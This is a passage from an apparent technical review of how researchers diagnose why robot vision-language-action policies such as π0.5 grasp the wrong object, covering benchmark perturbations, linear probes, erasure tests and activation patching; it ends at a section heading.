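The average gain that Fang and colleagues found after removing the familiar object hides large differences between models. π0.5 touched the named object in 39.3% of attempts before the removal and 68.5% afterward, and its success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. π0's touch rate rose from 70.9% to 92.7%. OpenVLA-OFT's rose from 6.8% to only 31.9%, so the familiar object cannot be the main reason for its remaining failures.

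Removing one object does not help a policy recognize another, which suggests that π0.5 could often find the named object before the removal. However, a policy that recognizes nothing would also touch the named object more often after a removal, because fewer objects are left to touch. Removal is therefore weaker evidence than a test that leaves the scene unchanged.

Fang and colleagues provide such a test in the form of a remedy, counterfactual action guidance. At each step, they compute one movement with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and exaggerate the difference:

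$$a=a_{\text{uncond}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{cond}}-a_{\text{uncond}})$$

With $\omega=1$, the robot makes its normal movement. The experiments with π0.5 used $\omega=1.5$. In the simplest version, the same unmodified policy produced both movements, and the robot touched the named object in 40.5% of attempts, up from 30.8%. When $a_{\text{uncond}}$ came from a separately trained, image-only policy, the robot touched the named object in 46.3% of attempts, and completions of the familiar task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%.

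Multiplying a difference by 1.5 adds no information about the scene, so in the attempts that the simplest version corrected, the instruction must already have been shifting the movement in a useful direction, but too weakly. This is evidence against a perception error in those attempts. In more than half of all attempts, however, the robot still did not touch the named object, and the policy may not have recognized it.

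Experiments on a real arm gave similar results. The researchers trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of picking up a Coke can and one each for cans of Sprite and Fanta. The arm went to the requested can in 29 of 30 attempts, so it could tell the cans apart. They then repeated the experiment with three identical white cups, using 20 demonstrations for the middle one. The arm went to the middle cup in eight of ten attempts when asked for the left cup, and in seven of ten when asked for the right. It grasped the middle cup successfully in all 15 of those attempts.

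The cups were identical, so confusion over appearance cannot explain those choices. The clean grasps make a control error unlikely too. The policy either was biased toward the middle cup or did not connect "left" and "right" with the cups' positions, and both are goal errors. In another experiment, the demonstrations showed an apple and then a banana being placed on a tray. When asked to move only the apple, the robot often moved the banana too. A failure to recognize the apple is very unlikely to have caused that mistake.

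### An instruction that retrieves another task

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made more drastic changes. In one LIBERO task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper on the empty spot where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with nonsense letters, the robot carried out the usual task. They concluded that the policies were recalling memorized action sequences. The grasp at an empty spot matches the table's prediction for a memorized trajectory.

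A flaw in the released code affects the tests with reworded or changed requests, but not those in which only the objects moved or changed appearance. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* reports that the program read each instruction from a file name that still had the old wording, but scored the robot on the new task. A policy that obeyed its instruction perfectly would therefore have failed. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the problem. It is unclear whether the nonsense instruction reached the policy, but the no-instruction tests by Fang's and Zhao's groups make the reported behavior plausible either way.

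*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* corrected the flaw and retested π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO's four sets of tasks. Success ranged from 90.8% to 99.0% with paraphrased instructions, from 11.0% to 53.0% with a different request, and from 9.4% to 46.6% with the positions of objects swapped. To check that the changed tasks were possible and that the instructions were now being delivered, the researchers wrote a program that read the target's name from the instruction and was given every object's position. It succeeded 90 times out of 100 on the set where π0.5 scored 11.0%.

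The researchers then made 381 recordings of π0.5 under altered instructions or scenes, and an annotator compared each with the original task, the changed task and other tasks from training. The robot carried out the original task in 200 rollouts, a different training task in 59 and a mixture in five. It followed the change, at least roughly, in 101. Only 16 rollouts had no coherent movement. The type of change made a great difference:

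| Change | Rollouts | Original behavior | Another training task | Followed the change | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| New object in the instruction | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| New destination, many tasks in one scene | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Several of these at once | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| New destination, bowl-placing tasks | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target and another object swapped, same instruction | 30 | 25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
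| Target shifted by 10 cm, same instruction | 30 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 1 |

The most surprising result is in the fourth row, where π0.5 switched in 21 of 30 rollouts to a task it knew from training that was neither the original task nor the requested one. The instruction did affect its behavior, since a policy that ignored language should have stayed with the original task, but a policy that understood the request should have carried it out. In the terms used for the mugs, this is an instruction misreading, and π0.5's control was good enough to complete a recognizable task.

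The paper calls the problem instruction-action binding. In an idealized version, the policy compares the instruction $\ell$ with the instructions $\ell_j$ it was trained on and retrieves the movements that belong to the nearest one:

$$k(\ell)=\arg\min_j\, d\big(f(\ell),f(\ell_j)\big)$$

Here $f$ turns an instruction into a numerical representation and $d$ measures the distance between two such representations. This is another shortcut, from the instruction to the movement, and it fits the demonstrations well if each instruction always came with nearly the same movement. Fang and colleagues emphasize the shortcut from the scene to the movement. One policy can use both, since in most of LIBERO either the scene or the instruction is enough to identify the task.

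The labels describe what a movement resembled, so an annotator might see a familiar task in an ambiguous motion. A second annotator labeled 117 of the recordings and agreed with the first on whether the behavior was familiar in 91% of them. An automatic comparison with the nearest demonstration agreed with the human labels in 87 of 99 cases. GR00T N1.7 behaved similarly in the same tests, with 73% familiar behavior, though 13% of its rollouts were incoherent.

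The researchers also looked inside π0.5. For 45 rollouts in which the robot had switched to another task, they compared the information the action expert receives from the backbone under the altered instruction with what it receives under each of ten training instructions in the same scene. In 34 of the 45, the closest match was the task the robot carried out. Matching the instructions by wording alone identified that task in 22. In a separate experiment, they replaced this information throughout a rollout with information computed for a different task. The arm ended nearer to that task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts and in none of 200 controls, but it never completed that task.

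If the explanation is right, demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements should help. A policy trained on 400 demonstrations from a single layout with a real arm succeeded in three of 40 attempts when objects were in new positions. With the same number of demonstrations spread over four mirrored layouts, it succeeded in 30, and in 35 when training also paired corresponding demonstrations. The improvement was limited to what the new data varied. In simulated bowl-placing tasks, a policy trained on mirrored layouts carried out the original placement in three of 30 rollouts with a new destination, down from 29. But when the instruction named a different object, the policy still usually completed the original task with the bowl, the only object the training instructions had asked the robot to move.

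One attempt at the repair made the policy worse, and the failure looks perceptual. Mirroring some scenes front to back left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, even though the robot now had to move differently. Success on the ordinary tasks dropped from 94% to 24%. The policy could no longer rely on the instruction alone, and the images apparently gave it too little information to tell the two layouts apart.

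### Following the wrong object

The last two rows of the table seem to contradict each other. When the target changed places with another object, π0.5 mostly went for the object now in the target's old place. When the target moved 10 cm, the arm usually followed it. The researchers combined the two changes in nine further rollouts, putting the wrong object 10 cm from the target's old place. In all nine, the arm went to the wrong object at its shifted position.

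This is strong evidence that the policy's visual control was intact. If the arm had repeated a stored movement, the gripper would have closed about 10 cm from the object. It had to use the camera images to find the object, adjust the reach and line up the fingers. Nine rollouts are few, but if they were independent, a policy that did this less than about 72% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of doing it in all nine. However, the object was already shifted when each rollout began. Moving it during the reach would be a harder test, because the policy would also have to correct a movement it had already begun.

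The result also helps make sense of the claim in *LIBERO-PRO* that policies reach for remembered coordinates. Zhou and colleagues report that success fell to zero for π0 and an older policy, OpenVLA, once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place. For π0.5, the limit was about 0.4 units. If the units are meters, as is usual in simulators, a 10-cm shift is within the range π0.5 could handle. A policy can strongly tend to reach toward one region of the table and still use vision to find an object within it.

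A policy can follow an object if it has accurate information about the object's position, even if it doesn't identify the object correctly. At least three policies would have behaved the same way in the nine rollouts. The first recognizes that the object is not the target but goes to it anyway because the instruction leads it to that region, which is a goal error. The second does not identify the object and reaches for the nearest thing it can grasp. The third mistakes the object for the target because the target was always in that place during training, which is a perception error.

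If someone swaps two mugs that always stood in the same places, a policy that chooses by place and one that identifies each mug by its place will make the same choices, so asking for the other mug would not tell the two policies apart. The same is true of the new object-place pairings in the Naver Labs study.

### When the edit changes more than one thing

Every test in the table assumes that the edit affects only the factor it is meant to change. An early study of distractors shows how this can fail. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, removed distractors from the camera image while the robot was working. A language model with image input first listed the objects that were irrelevant to the task. The system then blurred each of them in turn and measured how much the policy's planned movement changed:

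$$\Delta(r)=\frac{1}{KT}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t}\lVert a_t^{k}-\tilde a_t^{k}\rVert$$

Here $r$ is the blurred region, $a$ is the movement planned from the original image, and $\tilde a$ is the movement planned from the blurred image. The change between the two movements is averaged over $K$ samples and the $T$ steps of a chunk. If the average change exceeded 2 mm, the system painted the object out of the image.

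The researchers tried this with Octo, a small early policy, which had to put a carrot on a yellow plate. Octo succeeded in 67% of attempts on a clear counter, and five extra objects reduced its success rate by 40%. Painting out only the objects that affected its movement restored normal performance, but painting out all the irrelevant objects did not. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo's training images contained clutter, so an image with no clutter and with traces of editing was less like them. In a similar experiment, OpenVLA improved by 20% to 25% with either method.

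If someone erases the blue mug from the camera image and the robot then fails, the editing itself may have caused the failure. Taking the real mug off the table avoids traces of editing, but a table with one mug may also be unfamiliar to the robot. That unfamiliarity could explain a drop in performance. It is unlikely to explain an improvement, like the one Fang's group found after removing the familiar object, because an unfamiliar scene should make performance worse.

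Octo's most common mistakes were closing the gripper too early and missing the carrot. The carrot's position varied by only 1 to 3 cm between attempts, less than the width of the open gripper, so the other objects must have disturbed the movement. This makes $\Delta$ a poor measure of which object a policy is pursuing, because a blue mug can change the planned movement a lot by spoiling the grasp of the red one.

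New instructions have a similar problem. "Pick up the blue mug" names a different target, but it may also be a less familiar sentence, and it requires a different reach that the policy may have practiced less. In the experiment with the white cups, the policy had 20 times as many demonstrations for the middle cup as for either of the others. Rewording the request without changing its meaning controls for unfamiliar wording. π0.5 coped well with paraphrases in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, so unfamiliar wording alone is unlikely to explain its failures on changed requests. To control for unfamiliar movements, the engineer also needs evidence that the robot can reach and grasp the object when the choice is easy.

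Eight wrong choices in ten attempts are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Even with 100 attempts per condition, Zhao and colleagues found that repeated evaluations differed by up to five percentage points, so their scores of 74 and 72 are effectively equal. Replaying one recorded moment with several instructions removes variation from different starting scenes and earlier movements.

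Repeated attempts with one policy are also weak evidence of how it would perform if its developers trained it again. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, three policies trained with the same method and data but different random seeds succeeded on 15.6%, 21.8% and 28.8% of changed requests in the bowl-placing tasks. All three completed at least 98% of the original tasks.

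## Reading what the policy's activations contain

The nine rollouts in which π0.5 followed the wrong object could not show whether it had recognized that object. That evidence may be in the policy's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes from the images and the instruction. Researchers can test whether a particular fact is recoverable from the activations by training a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression, on them while leaving the policy unchanged.

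### Fitting a probe to the mugs

To find out whether a policy's activations encode the red mug's position, an engineer could set up several hundred scenes with a red and a blue mug. The red mug stands on the left in half of them, and the lighting, the table and the arm's starting position vary. The engineer runs the policy on each scene and stores the activations from one layer. The layer has a separate list of activations for each token, which is a small patch of the image or a piece of a word. Researchers often average the activations over tokens of one kind, such as all the patches from one camera, to get a single vector $x$ per scene.

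Each vector gets a label $y$, here "left" or "right". The probe computes a score for every possible label $c$ and picks the highest:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\,(Wx+b)_c$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ to minimize

$$-\sum_i \log \mathrm{softmax}(Wx_i+b)_{y_i}+\gamma\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, so the first term penalizes the probe for giving the correct label a low probability. The second term discourages large weights, which make it easier for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training scenes. For a quantity such as the mug's coordinates, the engineer fits a regression instead. Its usual score, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average.

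The probe is deliberately simple, because a large network trained on the same activations might learn to recognize red itself, and its success would be weak evidence about the policy. A linear probe succeeds only if the information is already in the activations in an easily readable form, but if it fails, the information may still be there in a form it cannot read. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore defines whether a network contains a concept only relative to a type of readout and a permitted error.

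### Ruling out accidental success

A probe that reads 4,096 numbers can usually sort a thousand training scenes perfectly even if their labels are random, so only its accuracy on new scenes counts. The engineer compares that accuracy with chance, which is 50% for two equally common labels and 10% for ten. If one label is more common, the engineer instead compares it with the higher accuracy that comes from always guessing that label. In *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a probe detected whether the gripper was touching the target with 91.3% accuracy, but always giving the more common answer would have been 65% accurate.

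The engineer can check the whole procedure by randomly shuffling the "left" and "right" labels and repeating every step. The score should then be near chance. If it is higher, the procedure itself is inflating the score, for example because the engineer tried every layer and reported the one that did best on the test scenes.

The test should also include objects and scenes that were not in the probe's training data. Otherwise, the probe may be detecting two particular mugs rather than color in general. Training the probe on red and blue bowls, blocks and cans, then testing it on mugs, would be more convincing.

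A probe can also pick up a different fact that correlates with the one of interest. Touching the target normally happens at a predictable stage of a grasp, so the contact probe might have been detecting the stage instead of contact. To check, the researchers moved the simulated object into the gripper early, or out of it during a grasp. The probe still detected contact well above chance.

A probe for "which object is the target" needs two further precautions. First, researchers have decoded which instruction a policy received in five VLAs, but a network can encode the words "red mug" without connecting them to either mug in the scene. The label should therefore be the requested mug's location, and the data should include the same scene with each mug requested. Second, in successful rollouts the arm is about to reach the requested mug, so the probe may learn to read the arm's destination instead.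 Including rollouts in which the arm goes somewhere other than the requested mug would distinguish the target from the destination.

### What a result would say about the mugs

Suppose the probes pass these checks, and the engineer applies them to rollouts in which the policy lifted the blue mug when asked for the red one.

| What the probes find | Explanation that gains support | What remains possible |
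|---|---|---|
| The colors are not decodable at any layer | Perception error | The policy encodes color in a form that a linear probe misses |
| The colors are decodable, but the requested mug's location is not | Goal error: the policy misread or ignored the instruction | The policy knows which mug it needs but registers its position poorly |
| The colors and the requested mug's location are both decodable | Goal error, or a control error if the grasp was clumsy | The information does not reach the part that generates movement |
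| The location probe points to the blue mug | An error in choosing, before the movement | Misperceived color, a misread word, or a probe that reads the arm's destination |

The third result is evidence against a simple perception failure, but it doesn't show that the policy used the information, because later layers may not use a pattern that a probe finds. The result also depends on which part of the policy the engineer probes. One policy's backbone distinguishes a target cube from a lookalike, but its action expert barely does, so probing only the backbone would overstate how well the policy separates the two.

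Testing the probe on failed rollouts is essential, because a probe that can read the mugs' colors when the policy succeeds may not be able to read them in the dim scene where the policy failed.

### Looking for the requested object

Ding, Zhao and colleagues (*Mind-VLA*, 2026) trained a small VLA with two extra objectives that pushed its activations toward a description of the three-dimensional shape of the object named in the instruction. They then trained linear probes to predict that description on nine objects and tested them on a tenth, repeating this so that each of the ten objects served once as the test object.

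At the best layer, the predicted and true descriptions had a similarity of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. Two policies without the extra objectives scored about 0.3 to 0.4. When used to pick the target out of the ten objects, the predictions were right 29% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Removing the target's name from the instruction lowered that rate to 2–4%.

The drop is good evidence that the instruction affects what the probe reads. The paper doesn't explain why the score fell below chance. A probe trained on nine shapes may tend to predict something resembling those nine, so that the held-out object is rarely the closest match. If so, a probe with no useful information would score below 10%, and 29% would be a stronger result than it appears.

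The result is only limited evidence about how the policy chooses its target. The researchers held each object out of the probe's training but not the policy's, so the policy may have learned which shape goes with which name without finding the object in the image. In the accompanying robot tests, with about a quarter of the target hidden, the policy succeeded in 54% of attempts, compared with 28% for a version whose activations the researchers had aligned with the whole scene. They counted picking up the wrong object as a failure but did not report those failures separately from missed grasps, so the tests don't show how often either version chose the wrong target.

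The probes in *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* address the question about the mugs more directly because they locate the target. The study examined MolmoBot, a policy with a backbone and an action expert of 36 layers each. The researchers moved the target to different places in simulated houses and trained a regression to predict its coordinates from the policy's activations. On houses held out of training, the regression reached an $R^2$ of 0.75. Part of this accuracy came from recognizing the house, since table height differs between houses. After the researchers subtracted each scene's average, the $R^2$ was 0.57.

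Within a scene, the target's position first became readable from the instruction's tokens at layer 12 and was clearest at layers 18 to 21. It appeared in the action expert from layer 18. A regression trained on the target's position alone followed the target when it moved, at least for the fixed camera, but one trained on the positions of all visible objects did not. MolmoBot thus seems to compute a location specifically for the object named in the instruction.

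An engineer could apply such a readout to a rollout in which the arm went to the blue mug instead of the red one. If the readout indicated the red mug, the backbone had probably matched the words to the right object, and the fault arose later. The researchers used the readout to map the network rather than to classify failures, so its reliability in failed rollouts is an open question.

### Distance and the erasure test

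The same study trained separate probes for the distance between gripper and target, one for distances below 15 cm and one for 15 to 70 cm. Their typical errors were 1.3 cm and 3.6 cm. To find out whether both probes relied on the same information, the researchers used an erasure test. If a probe reads distance along a direction $w$ of length 1, subtracting that component removes what it relied on:

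$$x' = x-(w^\top x)\,w$$

They then trained a new probe on what was left, erased its direction too, and repeated this up to 32 times. Erasing 32 directions for far distances lowered the $R^2$ for far distances from 0.84 to nearly zero, while near distances could still be read with an $R^2$ of 0.71. Erasing the near directions had the opposite effect. MolmoBot evidently encodes approach distance and grasping distance separately, which could help it be precise at the end of a reach.

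This test only altered recorded activations and retrained probes on them. The robot never acted on the altered activations, so the result shows how the network stores distance but not whether the robot's movements depend on either code.

A distance probe also reveals little about why a policy chose its target. The researchers found a similar two-part code in π0.5 and another VLA using recordings of real robots. The object's true position was unknown in these recordings, so they measured the distance to where the gripper eventually closed. If a robot lifts the blue mug, this is the distance to the blue mug, even if the person asked for a different one. Such a probe could show that the policy tracks its approach to a place, but not that it chose the right place.

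### Information that a policy may not use

*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) tested seven VLAs for twelve object properties, including mass, fragility, material, color and category, such as food or tool. It used 200 objects from one collection of robot recordings and 88 from another. GPT-4.1 labeled the objects from their names. Xu held out a fifth of the objects for testing and chose the best layer using only the training objects.

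On average, probes decoded all twelve properties above chance from the camera images, the object's name and the action tokens. The name was usually the best source. Probes of the name beat chance by 41 percentage points for category, 37 for material and 19 for mass. The mass probes judged which of two objects was heavier, where chance is 50%, so they were right about 69% of the time.

These probes don't show whether a policy can tell the mugs apart. The color label is an object's most characteristic color, so a banana counts as yellow even if the one on the table is green. Each instruction also named the object the robot was handling, and no probe had to distinguish a requested object from a competing one.

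Xu's second experiment is more useful as a warning about decodable information. In simulation, six policies handled containers whose mass Xu had increased. For some, the instruction revealed the change, as when "milk" became "full carton of milk" and its mass rose from 31.7 to 308.9 grams. For others, the contents were visible. People lift heavy objects more slowly, so Xu compared the ten movement commands that followed the grasp:

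$$R=\frac{\bar d_{OX}}{\tfrac12(\bar d_{OO}+\bar d_{XX})}$$

Here $\bar d_{OX}$ is the average difference between lifts of the original and the changed object, and $\bar d_{OO}$ and $\bar d_{XX}$ are the average differences between repeated lifts of the same object. A value near 1 means the change had no more effect than ordinary variation, and most values were near 1. SmolVLA lifted the "full" carton more slowly, but it also slowed down when the instruction called the carton "empty". Two other policies lifted faster when they could see the contents.

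The probes read an object's typical mass from policies that had not yet been fine-tuned on the simulated tasks, whereas the lifting test changed the mass of a particular container and used fine-tuned policies. The fine-tuned policies may never have encoded the change, so these results don't show that they encoded the new mass but failed to use it. A stricter test would probe for the container's new mass in the same rollouts in which the lift stayed the same.

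### Predicting the result of an action

The probes described so far are mostly static, since they read something about the current scene or task. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that robots also call for probes that predict what will happen if the arm makes a particular movement. In a static probe, one fixed set of weights $\gamma$ reads a quantity from the activations $\lambda(x)$ in state $x$. In an action-conditioned probe, the weights depend on a candidate movement $u$:

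$$\psi(F_u(x))\approx\langle\lambda(x),\gamma_\psi(u)\rangle$$

The quantity $\psi$ could be the height of a mug, and $F_u(x)$ is the state after the movement. The paper proves that, under certain smoothness conditions, some representation makes such predictions possible to any desired accuracy. The proof doesn't show that training produces this representation, so the researchers looked for it in OpenVLA-OFT.

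The task was to put a white mug on one plate and a yellow-and-white mug on another. The researchers carried out 32 candidate movements from each of 404 simulated states and trained probes to predict the outcomes. A static probe decoded the mugs' current heights well, but its predictions of their heights after a movement had an $R^2$ of only 0.64 and 0.62 for the two mugs. The action-conditioned probe scored 0.95 and 0.96.

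The action-conditioned probe scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on the mugs' change in position. A simpler probe, which assumed that a movement had the same effect in every state, scored between 0.80 and 0.95. Combining the scene and the movement therefore helped, but much of the accuracy didn't depend on it.

If a robot has lifted the wrong mug, this kind of probe could use the policy's activations from the moment of choice to predict the outcome of reaching for each mug. Correct predictions for both would suggest that the activations contained usable information about where the mugs were. But the researchers trained the probe on simulated outcomes, and the policy may never compare possible movements. Correct predictions also wouldn't show that the policy had the right goal.

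One example in the paper hints at this difference. The researchers used the probe to find changes to the activations that should bring the gripper closer to a chosen mug or keep it away. After 2.4 seconds, the gripper was 26.9 cm from the yellow-and-white mug with no change to the activations, 24.1 cm with the change meant to bring it closer, and 29.8 cm with the change meant to keep it away. The arm still headed for the white mug, which the task required it to move first. The direction they found with the probe affected the path by a few centimeters but did not determine the target.

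### When a model sees blue and answers yellow

The clearest attempt to distinguish encoding visual information from using it comes from research on models that answer questions about images. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) asked ten vision-language models to name the colors of objects in 493 pictures, where each object had an unusual color, such as a blue banana. Depending on the model, the pictured color prevailed over the usual color in 58% to 96% of cases. The researchers investigated whether the models had failed to encode the pictured color in the remaining cases, or had encoded it but favored the object's usual color, which they call an arbitration failure.

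Linear probes trained on seven of the models scored between 0.865 and 1.0 about a tenth of the way through the network, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The probes' average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between pictures the model answered correctly and pictures it got wrong.

The researchers also measured the distance between the activations for a blue banana and a yellow one. Across the ten models, the average distance for correct answers was 0.81 to 1.20 times that for wrong answers. The difference was not statistically significant in six models, and in three others the distance was larger for wrong answers. Only LLaVA-v1.5 had a significantly larger distance for correct answers, so weaker encoding may have contributed to its errors. Across individual pictures, the strength of encoding predicted success barely better than chance, with a score of 0.528.

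This is strong evidence against simple blindness in most of the models, though the paper acknowledges that probes trained on specific attributes would be a more targeted test. A classifier might, for example, detect recoloring without identifying the new color. Models with a larger final margin in favor of the visible color succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.847, but this result is less informative than it seems because the study defined success by which color the model favored at that final stage.

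The researchers also replaced activations from the blue-banana picture with activations from a yellow-banana picture. In nine models, this changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the unusual color to the usual one, so the models were using visual information from those layers. But after the replacement, the visual information and prior knowledge both supported "yellow", so the experiment doesn't show how prior knowledge overrides visual information when they conflict.

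Whether a model relies on the image or on prior knowledge also depends on the question. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman et al., 2026) used similar pictures but asked what color an object usually is. When the picture showed an unusual color, five models answered correctly in only 17.7% to 55.7% of cases, mostly because they reported the color in the picture. Two of the five were versions of PaliGemma, the model family that π0.5's backbone comes from. Since the models often followed the image when they should have used prior knowledge, a general tendency to let prior knowledge override the image would be a poor explanation for a robot's mistakes.

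### Why the result is only a hypothesis for robots

Similarly, a robot that lifts the blue mug might encode the colors correctly in its backbone but then reach according to a habit from training. However, a language model can learn a banana's usual color from text, whereas mugs have no usual color, so the competing influence in a robot is more likely to be a familiar position, scene or movement. The robot must also choose between two visible objects, while the question about the banana concerns only one.

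The networks differ too, since a question-answering model produces words and π0.5's action expert produces movements. Robot training can also change what the backbone encodes. Xu found that it made 11 of the 12 properties less decodable from the object's name, although decodability from images changed little on average. A robot policy built on PaliGemma could therefore still make errors on a picture that PaliGemma itself encodes well.

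Testing the hypothesis would require probing the robot policy itself, both in rollouts where the robot chooses the right mug and in rollouts where it chooses the wrong one. If the probes decoded the mugs' colors and the requested mug's location equally well in both groups, arbitration would become a plausible explanation. If they decoded this information less well only when the robot chose wrongly, poor perception or a misread instruction would be more likely.

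## Altering the policy's activations

A probe can read the colors of two mugs from a policy's activations without showing that the policy uses them. To find out, researchers change the activations while the policy is running and observe whether its behavior changes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to study goal misgeneralization.

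The network moves through a maze to find a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes passed it by on the way to the corner. Across about 5,000 mazes, predictions of this choice based on three distances, including the distance between the cheese and the fork in the path, were right 82.4% of the time, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time.

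About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, each a coarse map of the maze. The researchers found 11 grids in which high values marked the position of the cheese, and replaced them with the same grids from another maze. The policy's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different position in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same position. The difference shows that the policy uses the position stored in these grids, and the 11% suggests that the grids also carry some other information.

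Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the policy to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese worked better than any edit to the activations, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

In the terms used for the mugs, these edits are closer to an induced perception error than to a change of goal, because the policy still seems to be looking for cheese, but in a place where there is none. Another edit is harder to classify. The researchers computed the difference between the policy's activations for a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted it while the policy was running. The policy became much less likely to head for the cheese, as if it had lost interest, but the researchers note that the effect often resembled not perceiving the cheese. Successful steering shows that the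 altered activations affect the policy's behavior, but not whether they represent what it pursues or what it perceives.

### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. Suppose a robot asked for the red mug lifts it when a lamp is on, but lifts the blue mug when the lamp is off. The instruction, the mugs' positions and the arm's starting position are the same in both runs. An engineer records the activations in the lit run, then repeats the dim run and overwrites the activations $a_\ell$ at one layer $\ell$ with the recorded ones. The later layers continue from the new values.

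The engineer also needs a score $M$ for the planned movement, such as how many centimeters closer it ends to the red mug than to the blue one. The effect of the patch is then

$$R(\ell)=\frac{M_{\text{dim}}(a_\ell\leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{lit}})-M_{\text{dim}}}{M_{\text{lit}}-M_{\text{dim}}}$$

Lietzow and colleagues used this form of the calculation in their study of oddly colored pictures. A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the behavior of the lit run. If $M$ is 10 in the lit run, −10 in the dim run and 4 after the patch, then $R=(4+10)/20=0.7$, and the choice has flipped to the red mug. An average of 0.4 over many scenes could mean a complete flip in 40% of them or a partial shift in all of them with no flips, so the engineer should also count the flips.

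If the choice flips when the engineer patches the backbone, the two runs already differed there in a way that determined the choice. The action expert can evidently direct the arm to the red mug when it receives the right information. Patching only the image positions or only the word positions would narrow down where the relevant difference lies. Since only the lighting differed, a flip from patching the image positions would point to a perception error. If the wording of the request had differed instead, a flip from patching the word positions would point to a misread instruction.

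If the choice flips only when the engineer patches the action expert, the mistake may have arisen there, for example through a habit of reaching left. But late activations in the action expert may already encode the complete movement. Copying activations that encode a reach for the red mug would then produce that reach, whatever caused the original mistake. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes robot policies as encoding the coming action at the action positions, the instruction at the words and the scene at the image patches.

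The choice may also not flip wherever the patch is applied. Information can take several routes through the network, so a patch on one route may leave the old choice in place. In π0.5, for example, a patch at the backbone's tenth layer cannot change what the action expert took from the first nine. A control error in the arm itself would also produce no flip, because the policy would plan to reach for the red mug in both runs. π0.5's random starting noise could change a close choice, so both runs should use the same noise.

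Because the mugs stand in the same places in both runs, the engineer can't tell from a flip whether the copied activations encode "red mug" or "reach to the right". To find out, the engineer could record a run with the red mug on the right, then copy its activations into a run where the red mug is in the middle, the blue mug is on the left and the right spot is empty. If the patch has no effect, the arm goes left. If it transfers the choice of mug, the arm goes to the middle. If it transfers a movement, the arm goes right and the gripper closes on nothing.

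*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a vision-language model, separating patches that transfer a request, which the model then applies to the new layout, from patches that transfer the old layout. To guard against chance results, the study selected which parts of the network to patch using one set of examples, reported results on 500 others and compared them with patches to randomly chosen parts.

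### Where the instruction affects the movement

Wulff and Cangelosi used patching to find out where the instruction influences the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 random steps from recorded demonstrations of ten long LIBERO tasks and changed the instructions in five ways:

- They replaced a word with a synonym.
- They replaced a word with a more general one, such as "apple" with "fruit".
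- They reversed a direction, such as "left" to "right".
- They named an object that appears in no LIBERO scene.
- They removed the instruction.

They then copied activations from the run with the original instruction into the run with the changed one, layer by layer. The score was the error in the policy's predicted movement, compared with the demonstration. Exact patching requires a separate run for every layer and position, so the researchers first used an approximation called attribution patching:

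$$\mathrm{AP}(\ell)\approx\left(a_\ell^{\text{clean}}-a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\right)^{\top}\nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}}M$$

The gradient $\nabla M$ measures how a tiny change in each activation affects the score, and the formula assumes that larger changes have proportionally larger effects. The researchers checked some layers with exact patching.

In GR00T N1.7, the effects were concentrated in roughly the first ten of the action expert's 32 layers. In π0.5, whose action expert has 18 layers, they were strongest in the first few layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12. Reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had little effect, and in GR00T N1.7 the effect was about as small as that of using a synonym.

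The map of GR00T N1.7 is more reliable than the map of π0.5, because the approximation's correlation with exact patching was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and only 0.089 for π0.5. In π0.5, the two methods also gave effects of opposite sign for reversed directions. Exact patching still found strong effects in π0.5's early layers.

Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that their experiments show whether language influences the action, not whether the policy interprets it correctly. They compared every movement with the original demonstration, even when the new instruction asked for something else. If "the left plate" becomes "the right plate", a policy that correctly turns right and one that responds incorrectly will both depart from the demonstration, so the comparison can't distinguish them.

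The weak effect of absent objects suggests that the object's name had little influence on the movement, but it is limited evidence about how the policies choose a target. In many of the random steps, the robot was presumably already carrying something, so the name of the object to pick up would matter less. Sampling steps just before the arm commits to an object would be more informative.

### Steering the choice of object

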